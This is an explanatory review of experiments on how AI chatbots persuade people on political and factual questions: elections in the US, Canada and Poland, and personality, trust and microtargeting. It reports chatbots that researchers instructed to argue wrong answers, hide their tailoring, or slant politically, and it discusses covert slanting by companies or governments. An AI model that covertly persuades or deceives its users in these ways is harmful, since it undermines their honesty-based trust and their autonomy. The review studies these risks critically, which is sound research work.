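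A company could reach more people by slanting its chatbot's answers on many subjects. Around 6% of the Claude conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But outside auditors would have many more answers in which to find a broad slant.

How many votes a shift on a scale would change depends on how many people are close to changing sides. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 12% of its length, and support on the yes-or-no question changed by 21 percentage points. In Canada, a 10-point gap in candidate preference corresponded to gaps of 8 to 10 points in the share of people who said they would vote for each candidate. None of these experiments recorded how people voted.

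Participants might also have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because some of the AI's effect on political opinion remained up to ten months later. Their argument is convincing for the part that lasted, but less so for the much larger part that disappeared.

Opponents can use AI as well. In Canada, the model supporting the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, moved people 4.6 points towards him, and the one supporting his Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre, moved people 5.2 points the other way. A voter who talked to both might end up close to where they started, but none of these experiments had two models argue opposite sides to the same person. Vargiu and Nai also point out that real voters encounter many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

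Users may dislike a chatbot that tries to influence them. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that their chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that covertly persuaded its users could lose them to rivals. But people who dislike persuasion can still be persuaded. Participants thought the openly persuasive chatbot was far more biased than one that chatted about autumn, and it still changed their opinions.

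Several of these limits would be weaker in a country where the government controls every available chatbot. Users couldn't switch to a competitor, the opposition couldn't offer its own model, and independent auditors might not be allowed to publish their findings. All of these experiments took place in democracies, where people could check a chatbot's claims against a free press. They may underestimate what a slanted chatbot could do in a country without a free press, or overestimate it if citizens there already distrust everything the government tells them.

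## Experiments on whether political beliefs predict who is persuaded

People's party has been little help in predicting how far a message will move them, even though it makes their beliefs easy to guess. Many of the experiments were too small to detect modest differences between groups, so they are better evidence against large differences than against small ones. The most thorough study of the question predates chatbots.

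### Campaign advertisements in 2016

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they randomly assigned each person in a new sample to watch either one or two current political advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they would vote.

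An advertisement moved ratings of its target by an average of 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Political scientists often suspect that a small average hides large effects on particular groups that cancel out. Coppock and colleagues looked for such groups and mostly didn't find them. Independents were no easier to move than partisans, and people in closely fought states responded much like people elsewhere. The effects on candidate ratings, by viewers' party, were:

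| Viewers | Advertisements favouring Democrats | Advertisements favouring Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Independents | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Republicans | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Democrats responded to their own side's advertisements and not to the other side's, while Republicans responded about equally to both. This difference between the parties could be due to chance, so it does not establish that Democrats are the more partisan audience. Advertisements from a person's own side had an advantage of 0.13 points among Democrats and 0.01 among Republicans, and the gap between these estimates is only about 1.6 times its standard error (treating them as independent).

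"Little difference" also depends on the comparison. Democrats responded more than Republicans by 0.035 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.10. Even the top of that range is tiny on a five-point scale, but it is about twice the average effect, so the data don't rule out one party being considerably more responsive than the other in relative terms. One of the study's four formal tests also found more variation than chance would produce in how groups of viewers rated candidates after particular advertisements.

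### Moving in parallel

Coppock later defended a general version of the result in the book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), which argues that a persuasive message moves most groups in the direction it argues for, and by similar amounts. For example, a message might raise support for a carbon tax from 70 to 74 among Democrats and from 30 to 34 among Republicans. The parties are still 40 points apart, so an observer may wrongly conclude that the message had no effect.

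The rival view, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, is that people reason to defend their own side. Its strongest form predicts that unwelcome evidence pushes people further from the position it supports. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) gave 48 students the same mixed evidence about the death penalty, and both supporters and opponents reported becoming more extreme. But people's reports of how their own views have changed are unreliable. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) randomly assigned which evidence people saw and found no sign that unwelcome evidence pushed them further away.

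There are stronger objections to the parallel view than backlash. People's opinions often diverge when a party leader takes a position, because they learn which side their group is on as well as hearing an argument. A chatbot that openly speaks for a party might divide its audience similarly. The evidence for the parallel view also consists largely of comparisons between American parties. Coppock and colleagues did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, and they accept that some untested combination of message and audience might produce large effects.

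### Supporters and opponents of a candidate

Lin and colleagues ran chatbot experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots moved people who initially opposed the promoted candidate more than those who initially supported the candidate. In their reply to referees, printed in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers call this starkly inconsistent with motivated reasoning, since much of the persuasion came from unwelcome facts.

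Part of the explanation is simply a ceiling effect. Most supporters started at or very near the end of the 100-point scale, so they had little or no room to move further towards their candidate. The effect is clearest in the American data on turnout, where the chatbots also tried to make their own candidate's supporters more likely to vote. Half or more of each candidate's supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100%. Among the rest, hearing from their own side's chatbot rather than the other side's raised the stated chance of voting by 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 points for Harris supporters. Among those already at 100%, the figures were 0.8 and 0.5 points. A party with more certain voters would therefore look harder to influence, even if its members were otherwise the same.

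The overall turnout effects were almost the same for Trump supporters (2.2 points) and Harris supporters (2.1 points), as the parallel view predicts. But in Poland, the standard chatbot raised turnout intentions by 4.4 points among supporters of the liberal candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, and had no clear effect among supporters of his right-wing rival, Karol Nawrocki. In Canada, it had no clear effect on either side.

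Ceiling effects can't explain every difference. In the Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, the chatbot always argued against the views of people who felt strongly, so they all had plenty of room to move. Compared with a control group, strong opponents of legalisation moved 14.8 points towards it, while strong supporters moved 5.6 points against it. However, there were only 99 strong opponents, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests the researchers ran.

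### Voters on the left and right

Opponents of a candidate can move more than supporters without either the left or the right being more persuadable, because voters on each side oppose the other side's candidate. Comparing left and right requires testing whether the gap between people who heard opposing chatbots grows as voters' initial preference shifts from one candidate to the other. Lin and colleagues included this test in their planned analysis. The third column below shows how much the gap grew with each standard deviation of initial preference towards the right-wing candidate.

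| Election | Average gap | Change in gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 points | 0.8 | 0.04 to 1.5 |
| Canada | 10.0 points | 1.1 | −1.5 to 3.7 |
| Poland | 9.9 points | 2.1 | −1.3 to 5.6 |

In the United States, this implies a gap of about 3.7 points among voters one standard deviation closer to Trump than average, and 2.1 points among those one standard deviation closer to Harris. Someone could cite these results to argue that the right is easier to steer, since all three estimates are in the same direction.

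These results would be weak evidence that right-wing voters are easier for AI to persuade. The American estimate only just excludes zero, and the other two don't exclude it. If more Harris than Trump supporters started at the very end of the scale, they had less room to move, which could have produced the difference. The Polish result also depended on which AI model people talked to. With the GPT model, the gap grew by 6.2 points for each standard deviation towards Nawrocki, but with DeepSeek it shrank by 1.3. A stable trait of right-wing voters shouldn't disappear when the researchers change the chatbot. Preferring Trump to Harris also isn't the same as holding conservative beliefs, let alone valuing obedience.

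### Why comparing groups takes so many people

An experiment that is large enough to show that a message works is usually too small to show that it works better on one group than another. Suppose N people take part, half of them receive the message, and σ is the standard deviation of their answers. The standard error of the average effect is

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Now split the sample into two equal political groups. Each group has only N/2 people, so its own effect has a standard error √2 times as large. Subtracting one uncertain estimate from another increases the error by √2 again. The standard error of the difference between the groups is therefore

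$$\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This is twice the error of the average effect. Errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. Real differences are usually smaller. If one group responds at 1.25 times the average and the other at 0.75 times, the difference is half the average effect, and the study needs 16 times as many people.

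The American election experiment had 2,306 participants and a standard error of 0.44 for its average gap of 2.9 points. If its authors had divided the sample into two equal groups, they would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 2.5 points or more, almost as large as the average gap itself. To detect a difference of 0.7 points, a quarter of the average, they would have needed about 27,000 people. (They gained some precision by using each voter's exact preference instead of two groups, but not nearly that much.)

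Small samples also produce false discoveries. A researcher who tests 19 unrelated traits that make no real difference has a 62% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. Even a true difference tends to be exaggerated when first found, because a small study can detect it only if chance has made it look large. If journals had published only the statistically significant experiments by Coppock and colleagues, readers would have seen one advertisement that badly backfired in May and another that worked very well in October, and theorists could have invented a reason for each. Across all 59 experiments, most of that variation looks like noise.

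### What a search for responsive groups found

Lin and colleagues also used a method called a causal forest to search for the people their chatbots persuaded most. The program takes a random part of the sample and finds the trait and cut-off, such as being over 45, that split it into the two groups whose treatment effects differ most. It then splits each group the same way, producing a branching tree. After building many trees from different parts of the sample, it averages them to predict the effect on a person with any given profile. The method can find effects that depend on combinations of traits nobody thought to test, such as a message that works only on young people with little interest in politics.

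In Canada, the researchers gave the forest 19 traits, including political orientation, social and economic conservatism, belief in God, warmth towards each main party, initial candidate preference, age, income, education and attitudes to AI. In Poland, they used the same traits except ethnicity. They ranked the traits by how often and how early the trees used them to divide people.

Trust in AI was the top-ranked predictor in Canada, where people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Age ranked first in Poland, where older people were harder to persuade. In a summary of the forests for referees, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports that more politically involved people were consistently harder to persuade and people with more trust in AI were easier to persuade. It found no sign that gender, education or race mattered. The summary doesn't mention ideology, conservatism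 or religious belief as predictors.

In both countries, the best single predictor was something other than political belief. This is useful evidence against the idea that left-wing or right-wing views are the main factor in who can be steered, but the ranking may be misleading. Political orientation, the two conservatism scales and warmth towards parties overlap heavily. When several traits provide much the same information, trees sometimes use one and sometimes another, so each looks less important than the group is. Trees also tend to favour traits with many possible cut-offs, which may have given trust in AI, rated on a 100-point scale, an advantage over conservatism, rated on a five-point one.

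The researchers had data on only 766 people for the Canadian forest, and they reserved some of it to check the forest's predictions. At the referees' request, they labelled the whole analysis exploratory. The forests also included no measure of authoritarianism or collectivism, so the researchers couldn't use them to test the claim that people who value obedience or put their group first are easier to steer.

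### A warning that the chatbot is biased

People's politics may matter more when they think a chatbot favors the other side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans in a preregistered experiment, one whose plan is published before the data are collected. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, then tried to change the participant's mind over three rounds.

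Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first received no information, and the second read that AI can be biased, but not in which direction. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, so Republicans read about left-wing sources and Democrats about right-wing ones. The fourth read this too, learned that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given money to the other side, and saw a photograph of him with one of its politicians.

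Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and the neutral one made no clear difference. Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22% after the strongest warning.

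The strongest warning may have reduced persuasion by somewhat more than 28%. Every participant at least moderately agreed at the start, and some people in such a group will give a lower answer the second time even without seeing an argument. If this accounts for 0.2 points of the fall in agreement, the warning removed about a third of the real persuasion.

The warning reduced persuasion more among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40). The strongest warning reduced persuasion by roughly 0.4 points among Democrats and 0.3 among Republicans, estimated from that p-value and assuming equal numbers from each party. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.3 points either way. Republicans who saw no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, so a warning may have added less to what they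 already believed.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no clear sign that the warning worked differently on strong partisans, on people who disliked the other party most, or on people who trusted AI more. Low statistical power is a problem here too. They had planned for about 500 people in each group, enough to detect the warning's average effect. But a difference between the parties would have had to be almost 0.5 points for them to have a good chance of detecting it, which is larger than the average effect of 0.34.

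In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little evidence that they simply dismissed what the chatbot said. This looks like the motivated reasoning that did not appear in the advertising experiments, and it appeared here once people had a reason to see the messenger as an opponent. A party that openly controls a chatbot should therefore expect it to persuade the other party's voters less, but still to persuade some of them, because the chatbot changed many minds even after the strongest warning.

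### Whether conservatives or liberals are more gullible

The difference between left and right seems clearer in research on misinformation. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation*, combined data from 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether news headlines were true. They measured the ability to tell true headlines from false ones separately from a general readiness to call headlines true, because someone who believes everything will get every true headline right. Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true headlines from false ones.

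People were also more likely to call a headline true when it suited their politics, and this tendency seems about equally common among liberals and conservatives. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combined 51 experiments that tested whether people judge the same information more favourably when it supports their views. Liberals and conservatives did so to almost the same degree. Baron and Jost (2019) replied in *False Equivalence* that such experiments can't easily distinguish bias from sensibly relying on what one already knows, and that other research finds differences in how liberals and conservatives think.

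If liberals and conservatives are both more likely to believe claims that suit their politics, one side can believe more falsehoods just because more of the falsehoods in circulation suit it. Suppose everyone believes 60% of the false headlines that suit their politics and 30% of those that don't. If two thirds of the false headlines in circulation favour the right and the rest favour the left, conservatives will believe 50% of them and liberals 40%, although the two groups are equally credulous.

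The real supply of false political claims does seem to be uneven. Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Conservatives' Susceptibility to Political Misperceptions*, asked Americans every two weeks for six months about political claims that had recently spread widely on social media. Conservatives were worse at telling true claims from false ones. This was partly, but not entirely, because the popular falsehoods tended to favour conservatives while the popular truths tended to favour liberals. So there is fair evidence that American conservatives and liberals differed in this period, and good reason to think the difference partly reflects the claims they saw. Chatbots could widen it, since the models that Lin and colleagues told to support right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

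Researchers can avoid a similar imbalance by choosing claims that don't all suit one party, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did with economic misconceptions. 93% of the people they first surveyed held at least one of these misconceptions.

Even if one side did hold more false beliefs, that wouldn't show it is easier to persuade. Some people may hold a false belief because they resist new arguments, which would make them as hard for a propagandist to persuade as for a fact-checker. But many people with false beliefs are open to new arguments. In the economics experiment, ChatGPT reduced mistaken beliefs among both Democrats and Republicans.

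## Experiments on personality, thinking style and trust in AI

Studies have so far found only weak links between personality and how easily a chatbot persuades someone, and their results often conflict on whether a trait makes people easier or harder to persuade. Personality would seem a better predictor than party, because psychologists design personality scales to measure lasting differences between people. Most of the studies use the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Some also measure trust in AI or need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

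### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim, in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four conversations with a chatbot, one a week. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a small model from Mistral, and gave them one topic for all four conversations: climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their own view, and the chatbot replied. In the first three rounds, the website offered them ready-made challenges, such as asking the model whether it was sure.

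After each conversation, participants used sliders to rate how strongly they held their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. Most people's conviction changed little from week to week. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of reported change, with more trusting people reporting more. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also reported more change.

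The researchers measured how well these and other features predicted reported change with a statistic called R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the model's predictions}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

A machine-learning model that chose from 58 features of the people and their conversations had an R² of 0.34, where 0 means predicting no better than guessing the average and 1 means predicting perfectly. Its typical error was 25 points on the 100-point slider, only about a fifth less than the error of about 31 points from guessing the average.

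Even 0.34 may be too high, because the researchers chose which features to keep by how well they predicted answers in the same data. If the program was trained on some of a person's conversations and tested on others, it could also have partly identified that person from their age, household and personality scores.

A more conventional model scored 0.17 using everything the researchers had measured, including the topic, the chatbot and the emotional tone of the conversation. The score rose to 0.55 when the model also included a baseline for each participant. Someone who answers 80, 75, 85 and 80 over four weeks has a high baseline, but the model estimates this from those same answers, so it couldn't predict a new person's answers. The increase means that people differed consistently in ways the measured traits didn't capture. Some may be easier to influence, or they may just tend to choose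 higher numbers on the sliders.

### Whether everyone else was immune

This evidence is much too weak to support the word "only" in the title. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so nobody knows how their views would have changed over a month without one. A trait can also predict who is persuaded more without anyone being immune. If a chatbot moved half of its users by 5 points and the other half by 15, a trait could separate the two groups perfectly even though the chatbot had persuaded everyone.

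The outcome measure is also a problem because it relies on self-report. Graham and Coppock found that people are poor judges of whether something has changed their minds, and Carrillo and colleagues themselves advise reading the answers as people's sense of having been influenced. The slider also didn't record which way a view had changed, so someone who became more worried about the climate could give the same score as someone who became less worried.

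Some of the pattern might also come from a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements. People with this habit would tend to say that they trust chatbots and are outgoing, and then that the conversation had changed their views. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited finished all four conversations, so those who found chatbots tiresome had probably dropped out.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. On each issue, they randomly assigned people to a chatbot told to argue one side, a chatbot left to talk naturally, a neutral chatbot or no conversation. The chatbots told to argue one side moved opinion by more than 10 percentage points compared with those left to talk naturally. The researchers had expected the effects to depend on how familiar people were with language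 models, how much news they followed and how interested they were in politics, but found no sign that they did. People moved less when the chatbot argued against their own party, which was the only difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

### A scale built to measure susceptibility

Psychologists have tried to measure susceptibility directly, for example with the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale. Its second version has ten parts, covering traits such as self-control, attitude to advertising and need for cognition. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave this version to American students in three experiments with 671 participants.

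The students first answered 30 questions with correct answers on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then received advice on five of their answers, usually in a conversation with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, often a wrong one. In the third experiment, the last conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. When students hadn't been told whether the model's earlier answers were right, it persuaded 44% of them to give up their correct answer.

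Persuasion was common enough for a good susceptibility scale to predict, but within each experiment the scale was only weakly and inconsistently related to who gave in. When the three experiments were pooled, participants who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the adviser's answer. This link is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who changed their answer.

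Need for cognition accounted for most of that link. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 points less likely to adopt the adviser's answer. It was the only one of the ten parts that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and this was clear only for changes in confidence, not for changes of answer.

Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly and were more confident, but the adviser persuaded them just as often. Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think through an argument may help more than knowledge of the field. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and the self-rated experts were mostly undergraduates with some coursework, so a professional physicist might do better.

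The students filled in the scale after their conversations. By then, some had learned that the adviser had fooled them several times, which could have changed how gullible they thought they were. The study also had no group that answered the questions twice without talking to the adviser. If people who dislike hard thinking guess more, they will change more answers whatever the adviser tells them.

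### Why need for cognition pointed both ways

Need for cognition was associated with more change in Italy and less in the American experiments. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things.

The students had to choose between two answers while a fluent adviser argued for one of them. To resist a wrong answer, they had to find the mistake in the argument, which takes effort. The Italians discussed broad topics on which they had written their own opinions. Someone who enjoys thinking may have explored the chatbot's points, found a few interesting and reported that the conversation had changed their views, while keeping their original position.

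According to an older theory in psychology, people who enjoy thinking examine arguments closely, so good arguments should persuade them more and bad ones less. People who don't enjoy it are thought to rely more on cues such as how confident or expert the speaker seems. If this is right, need for cognition should have protected the students mainly when the adviser was wrong, and might even have made them more willing to accept a correct answer. The published estimate averages over correct and incorrect advice, so it can't test this prediction.

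The wording of the questionnaires could also have contributed. In the American scale, people show a low need for cognition by agreeing with statements such as "I would rather do something that requires little thought". Other questionnaires include statements such as "I enjoy solving complex problems", where agreement shows a high need for cognition. Someone who tends to agree with any statement would score low on the first kind and high on the second. If that person also tends to agree with chatbots, need for cognition will seem to have opposite effects depending on the wording. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but researchers could check by using equal numbers of both kinds of statement.

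How much people enjoy thinking is a poor basis for a propagandist to choose targets, because people who enjoy it may be harder to fool with a false claim but easier to persuade with a selection of true ones.

### Agreeable people and extraverts

Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, measured opinions before and after a political message instead of asking people whether their views had changed. In November 2018 they asked 1,199 Americans about free trade and about slowing the economy to limit climate change. Each person then read a counterargument to their own position, presented as from an unbiased expert report, and answered again. On each issue, about 43% moved towards the argument and roughly one in eight changed sides.

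The researchers had predicted how eight traits would affect persuasion. They were right only that conscientious people would be harder to persuade, and that effect was weak. Four traits had the opposite effect to the one predicted on at least one measure. Among people who had moved towards the argument, extraverts and those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to change sides, and agreeable people were less likely to. People who were more narcissistic moved further. The other three traits, including openness, had no clear effect.

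This experiment had no control group either. Between 8% and 9% of people moved away from the argument, which suggests that some answers simply varied between one question and the next. The researchers left these people out of the analysis, so only changes towards the argument counted, and a trait that makes people answer carelessly could look like susceptibility. Each Big Five score also came from just two statements.

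*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people in Britain. They were told about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier, and that experts recommended setting money aside for its risks. A chatbot based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating. Of the people who had first approved this budget, between 54% and 60% then rejected it, depending on the chatbot's style. None of the Big Five traits predicted how much confidence in the experts fell, although the study could easily have missed a small effect. More agreeable people were less likely to reject the budget.

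In *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), one participant tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to Save the Children. Agreeable people and people who cared more about others were more likely to donate. They might have donated without any persuasion, which the study could not test because everyone was asked.

| What people could do | What more agreeable people did |
|---|---|
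| Report that a chatbot had changed their views | Reported more change |
| Change sides after reading an expert report | Changed sides less often |
| Reject experts' advice after talking to a chatbot | Rejected it less often |
| Donate to charity after another person asked | Donated more often |

These results make more sense if agreeableness is about getting along with others rather than a general openness to persuasion. The two advisers in the flood experiment disagreed, so an agreeable person could please only one of them, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that such people sided with the experts. An agreeable person may also tell a researcher that the conversation influenced them because saying so seems polite.

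What people agree to do can be a poor predictor of what they actually do. In the charity study, 88 people agreed during the conversation to donate but gave nothing.

### Trust in AI

Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor in these studies. It was the strongest predictor in Italy and among the Canadian voters in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. Trust could plausibly make people easier to steer, since they have less reason to check an adviser they think is reliable. But it is an existing belief about AI rather than a personality trait, and it can change quickly.

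The students learned to distrust a bad adviser when they found out how it had performed. In the third experiment, when the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, students accepted the chatbot's incorrect final answer 67% of the time if it had always been right before, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

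People may also follow a chatbot they say they don't trust. In the first experiment, students who had seen their chatbot give four wrong answers rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still adopted its answer to the final question 61% of the time. They had been unsure of their own answer to that question, so a fluent argument may have been enough to persuade them.

The British experiment found a similar gap. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI thought the chatbot was less competent but were more likely to follow its argument against the experts. Participants who considered the chatbot competent lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt more emotionally comfortable relying on it lost less. Participants were asked about trust only after they had made their decisions, so some may have called the chatbot competent because it had just convinced them.

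This makes trust both useful to a government and fragile. People may come to trust a chatbot because it is right about recipes and train times, and its owner can then exploit that trust on political questions. A voter quickly notices a wrong train time, but may never find out whether a claim about a minister was true.

### Authoritarianism and individual collectivism

The popular argument about compliant populations depends on two traits that these experiments didn't measure. One of them is usually measured with a scale called right-wing authoritarianism. *Neuroanatomical correlates of system-justifying ideologies* describes this trait as a combination of submission to authority, aggression and attachment to convention. "Right-wing" here means support for a society's established authorities, whatever their economic views.

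The most famous research on obedience is mainly about situations, rather than whether such people obey orders more readily. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% obeyed up to the highest voltage. Eight features of the situation affected the rate, including how legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how far away he was, and whether other people urged the participant to disobey.

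Traits could still matter, because people given the same orders often behaved differently. In a 1966 follow-up, Alan Elms and Milgram compared 20 men who had obeyed with 20 who had refused, and the obedient men scored higher on an early questionnaire about authoritarianism. This is suggestive, but the sample was small, and the men answered after the experiment, when those who had given what they believed were dangerous shocks had a reason to think well of obedience.

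Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that people who do terrible things under orders may identify with the authority and believe in its cause. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* disputes this, noting that more than 60% of participants obeyed fully in one of Milgram's best-known versions, even though experts judged that participants would identify more with the victim than with the experimenter.

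If identification matters, authoritarian people might readily believe a chatbot from a government they support and reject one from a government they despise. An average across both chatbots could then show no effect of authoritarianism, even though the trait strongly affected responses to each. And if people obey without agreeing, a test that measures only their opinions will miss their obedience.

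No published experiment seems to have measured authoritarianism or individual collectivism before people talked to a persuasive AI and then tested whether either trait changed the AI's effect on them. The closest result on authority comes from Wang and colleagues, who measured how much people valued authority before a human asked them to donate. Among those who valued it more, personal questions from the persuader were associated with fewer donations. But the study compared ten persuasion strategies with 23 psychological scores in a sample of 252 people. That makes 230 possible combinations, of which about 11 would look significant by chance.

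On collectivism, *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) compared European American, African American and Chinese participants. People from cultures that see the self as closely connected to others preferred AI with more capacity to influence, while people from cultures that stress independence wanted more control over it. The study provides evidence about what groups of people want, but it did not test whether any argument changed people's minds. Someone may like the idea of an influential AI and still reject its argument for a new tax.

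A proper test would first measure how authoritarian and how collectivist people are, then randomly assign them to talk with a persuasive chatbot or have an unrelated conversation. It would also vary who appeared to run the chatbot, and record people's private opinions separately from whether they obeyed a request. Until someone does this, the claim that AI can more easily steer authoritarian or collectivist people is a guess.

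### How much a score reveals about one person

Suppose a government gave everyone the susceptibility scale and sent its chatbot only to the higher-scoring half. If the chatbot normally persuaded 50 people in every 100, and the scale worked as well as it did among the students, the chatbot would persuade about 53 in every 100 of the people it was sent to, compared with the 47 it would have persuaded in the other half. A questionnaire that predicted twice as well would raise the 53 to 56.

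Three extra people in every hundred could matter to a campaign with millions of targets, if testing them cost almost nothing. But the score would be nearly useless for judging one person. If one person scored a standard deviation above average and another a standard deviation below, their chances of being persuaded would be about 54% and 46%. If the chatbot persuaded only one of them, that person would be the low scorer about 42% of the time. Matching messages to personality might make such scores more useful, if the matching works.

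Letting people see whether the chatbot had been right made a much larger difference. In the third American experiment, a chatbot that had been wrong every time persuaded 21% of students when they could see its record and 48% when they couldn't. A government that wanted people to believe a dishonest chatbot would gain far more by silencing fact-checkers than by testing people's personalities.

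## Experiments on whether knowing a person's profile helps AI persuade them

A profile could help a persuader decide whom to approach or what to say to each person. Campaigners call both microtargeting, but they depend on different facts about people. Suppose a list of facts about a new tax would move Anna's opinion by 12 points and Ben's by 6, while a personal story would move them by 8 and 4. A campaign with time for only one conversation should choose Anna, so a profile showing that she is easier to persuade would help. The profile wouldn't help the campaign choose a message, because the list of facts works better on both of them. Personalising messages helps only when different people respond best to different messages.

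### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Experiments before 2025 gave conflicting results, partly because researchers compared personalised messages with different baselines. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) showed people AI-written political messages that suited either liberals or conservatives. People rated the messages that matched their own ideology as more persuasive, and were willing to donate more to politicians who used them. For each standard deviation by which a person was more liberal, they were willing to give about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to the politician with the liberal message.

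A comparison like this can make personalisation look useful when it adds nothing. If a generic message and a matching message both move people by 5 points, and a mismatched one moves them by 3, the matching message beats the mismatched one by 2 points, but the campaign would do just as well with the generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, suggests that this is a real problem. In both of its experiments, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, but messages tailored to the right person beat generic ones in only one of them.

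In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic details and told it to write political messages tailored to them. They also told it to hide the tailoring, because voters dislike microtargeting. The details did not make the messages more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that tailoring might work with better models or other methods, and suggested that their result could be a lower bound on its effect.

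A newer experiment, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), compared a generic message with one written for the individual, on immigration and on what schools should teach. Both types changed opinions, but again the personalised ones had no clear advantage. Petrova (2026) explains in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that the researchers checked the texts and found the same core arguments in every version. The model had used people's details to change how it presented the case, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether choosing different arguments for different people would help.

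### What a profile adds to a conversation

The most widely quoted evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which people debated either a human or GPT-4 live. According to Noels and colleagues, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, and significantly more persuasive when it had basic personal information about the other debater. With that information, its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than a human's. If human debaters persuaded 40 people in 100, GPT-4 would persuade about 55.

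But the 81.2% compares an AI that had personal information with human debaters, so it includes any advantage the AI would have had without the information. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misreads both the number and the field when it cites the figure as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. GPT-4's advantage over humans was statistically significant only when it had the information, but this is weak evidence that the information helped, because one result can be significant and another not even when the two are close. The experiment needed to show a clear difference between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it.

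Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison in their British experiments, using three methods:

- They added the participant's initial opinion, and written reasons for it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with those answers and nine further details, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
- They gave the same information to a second model that picked the most persuasive of several draft replies.

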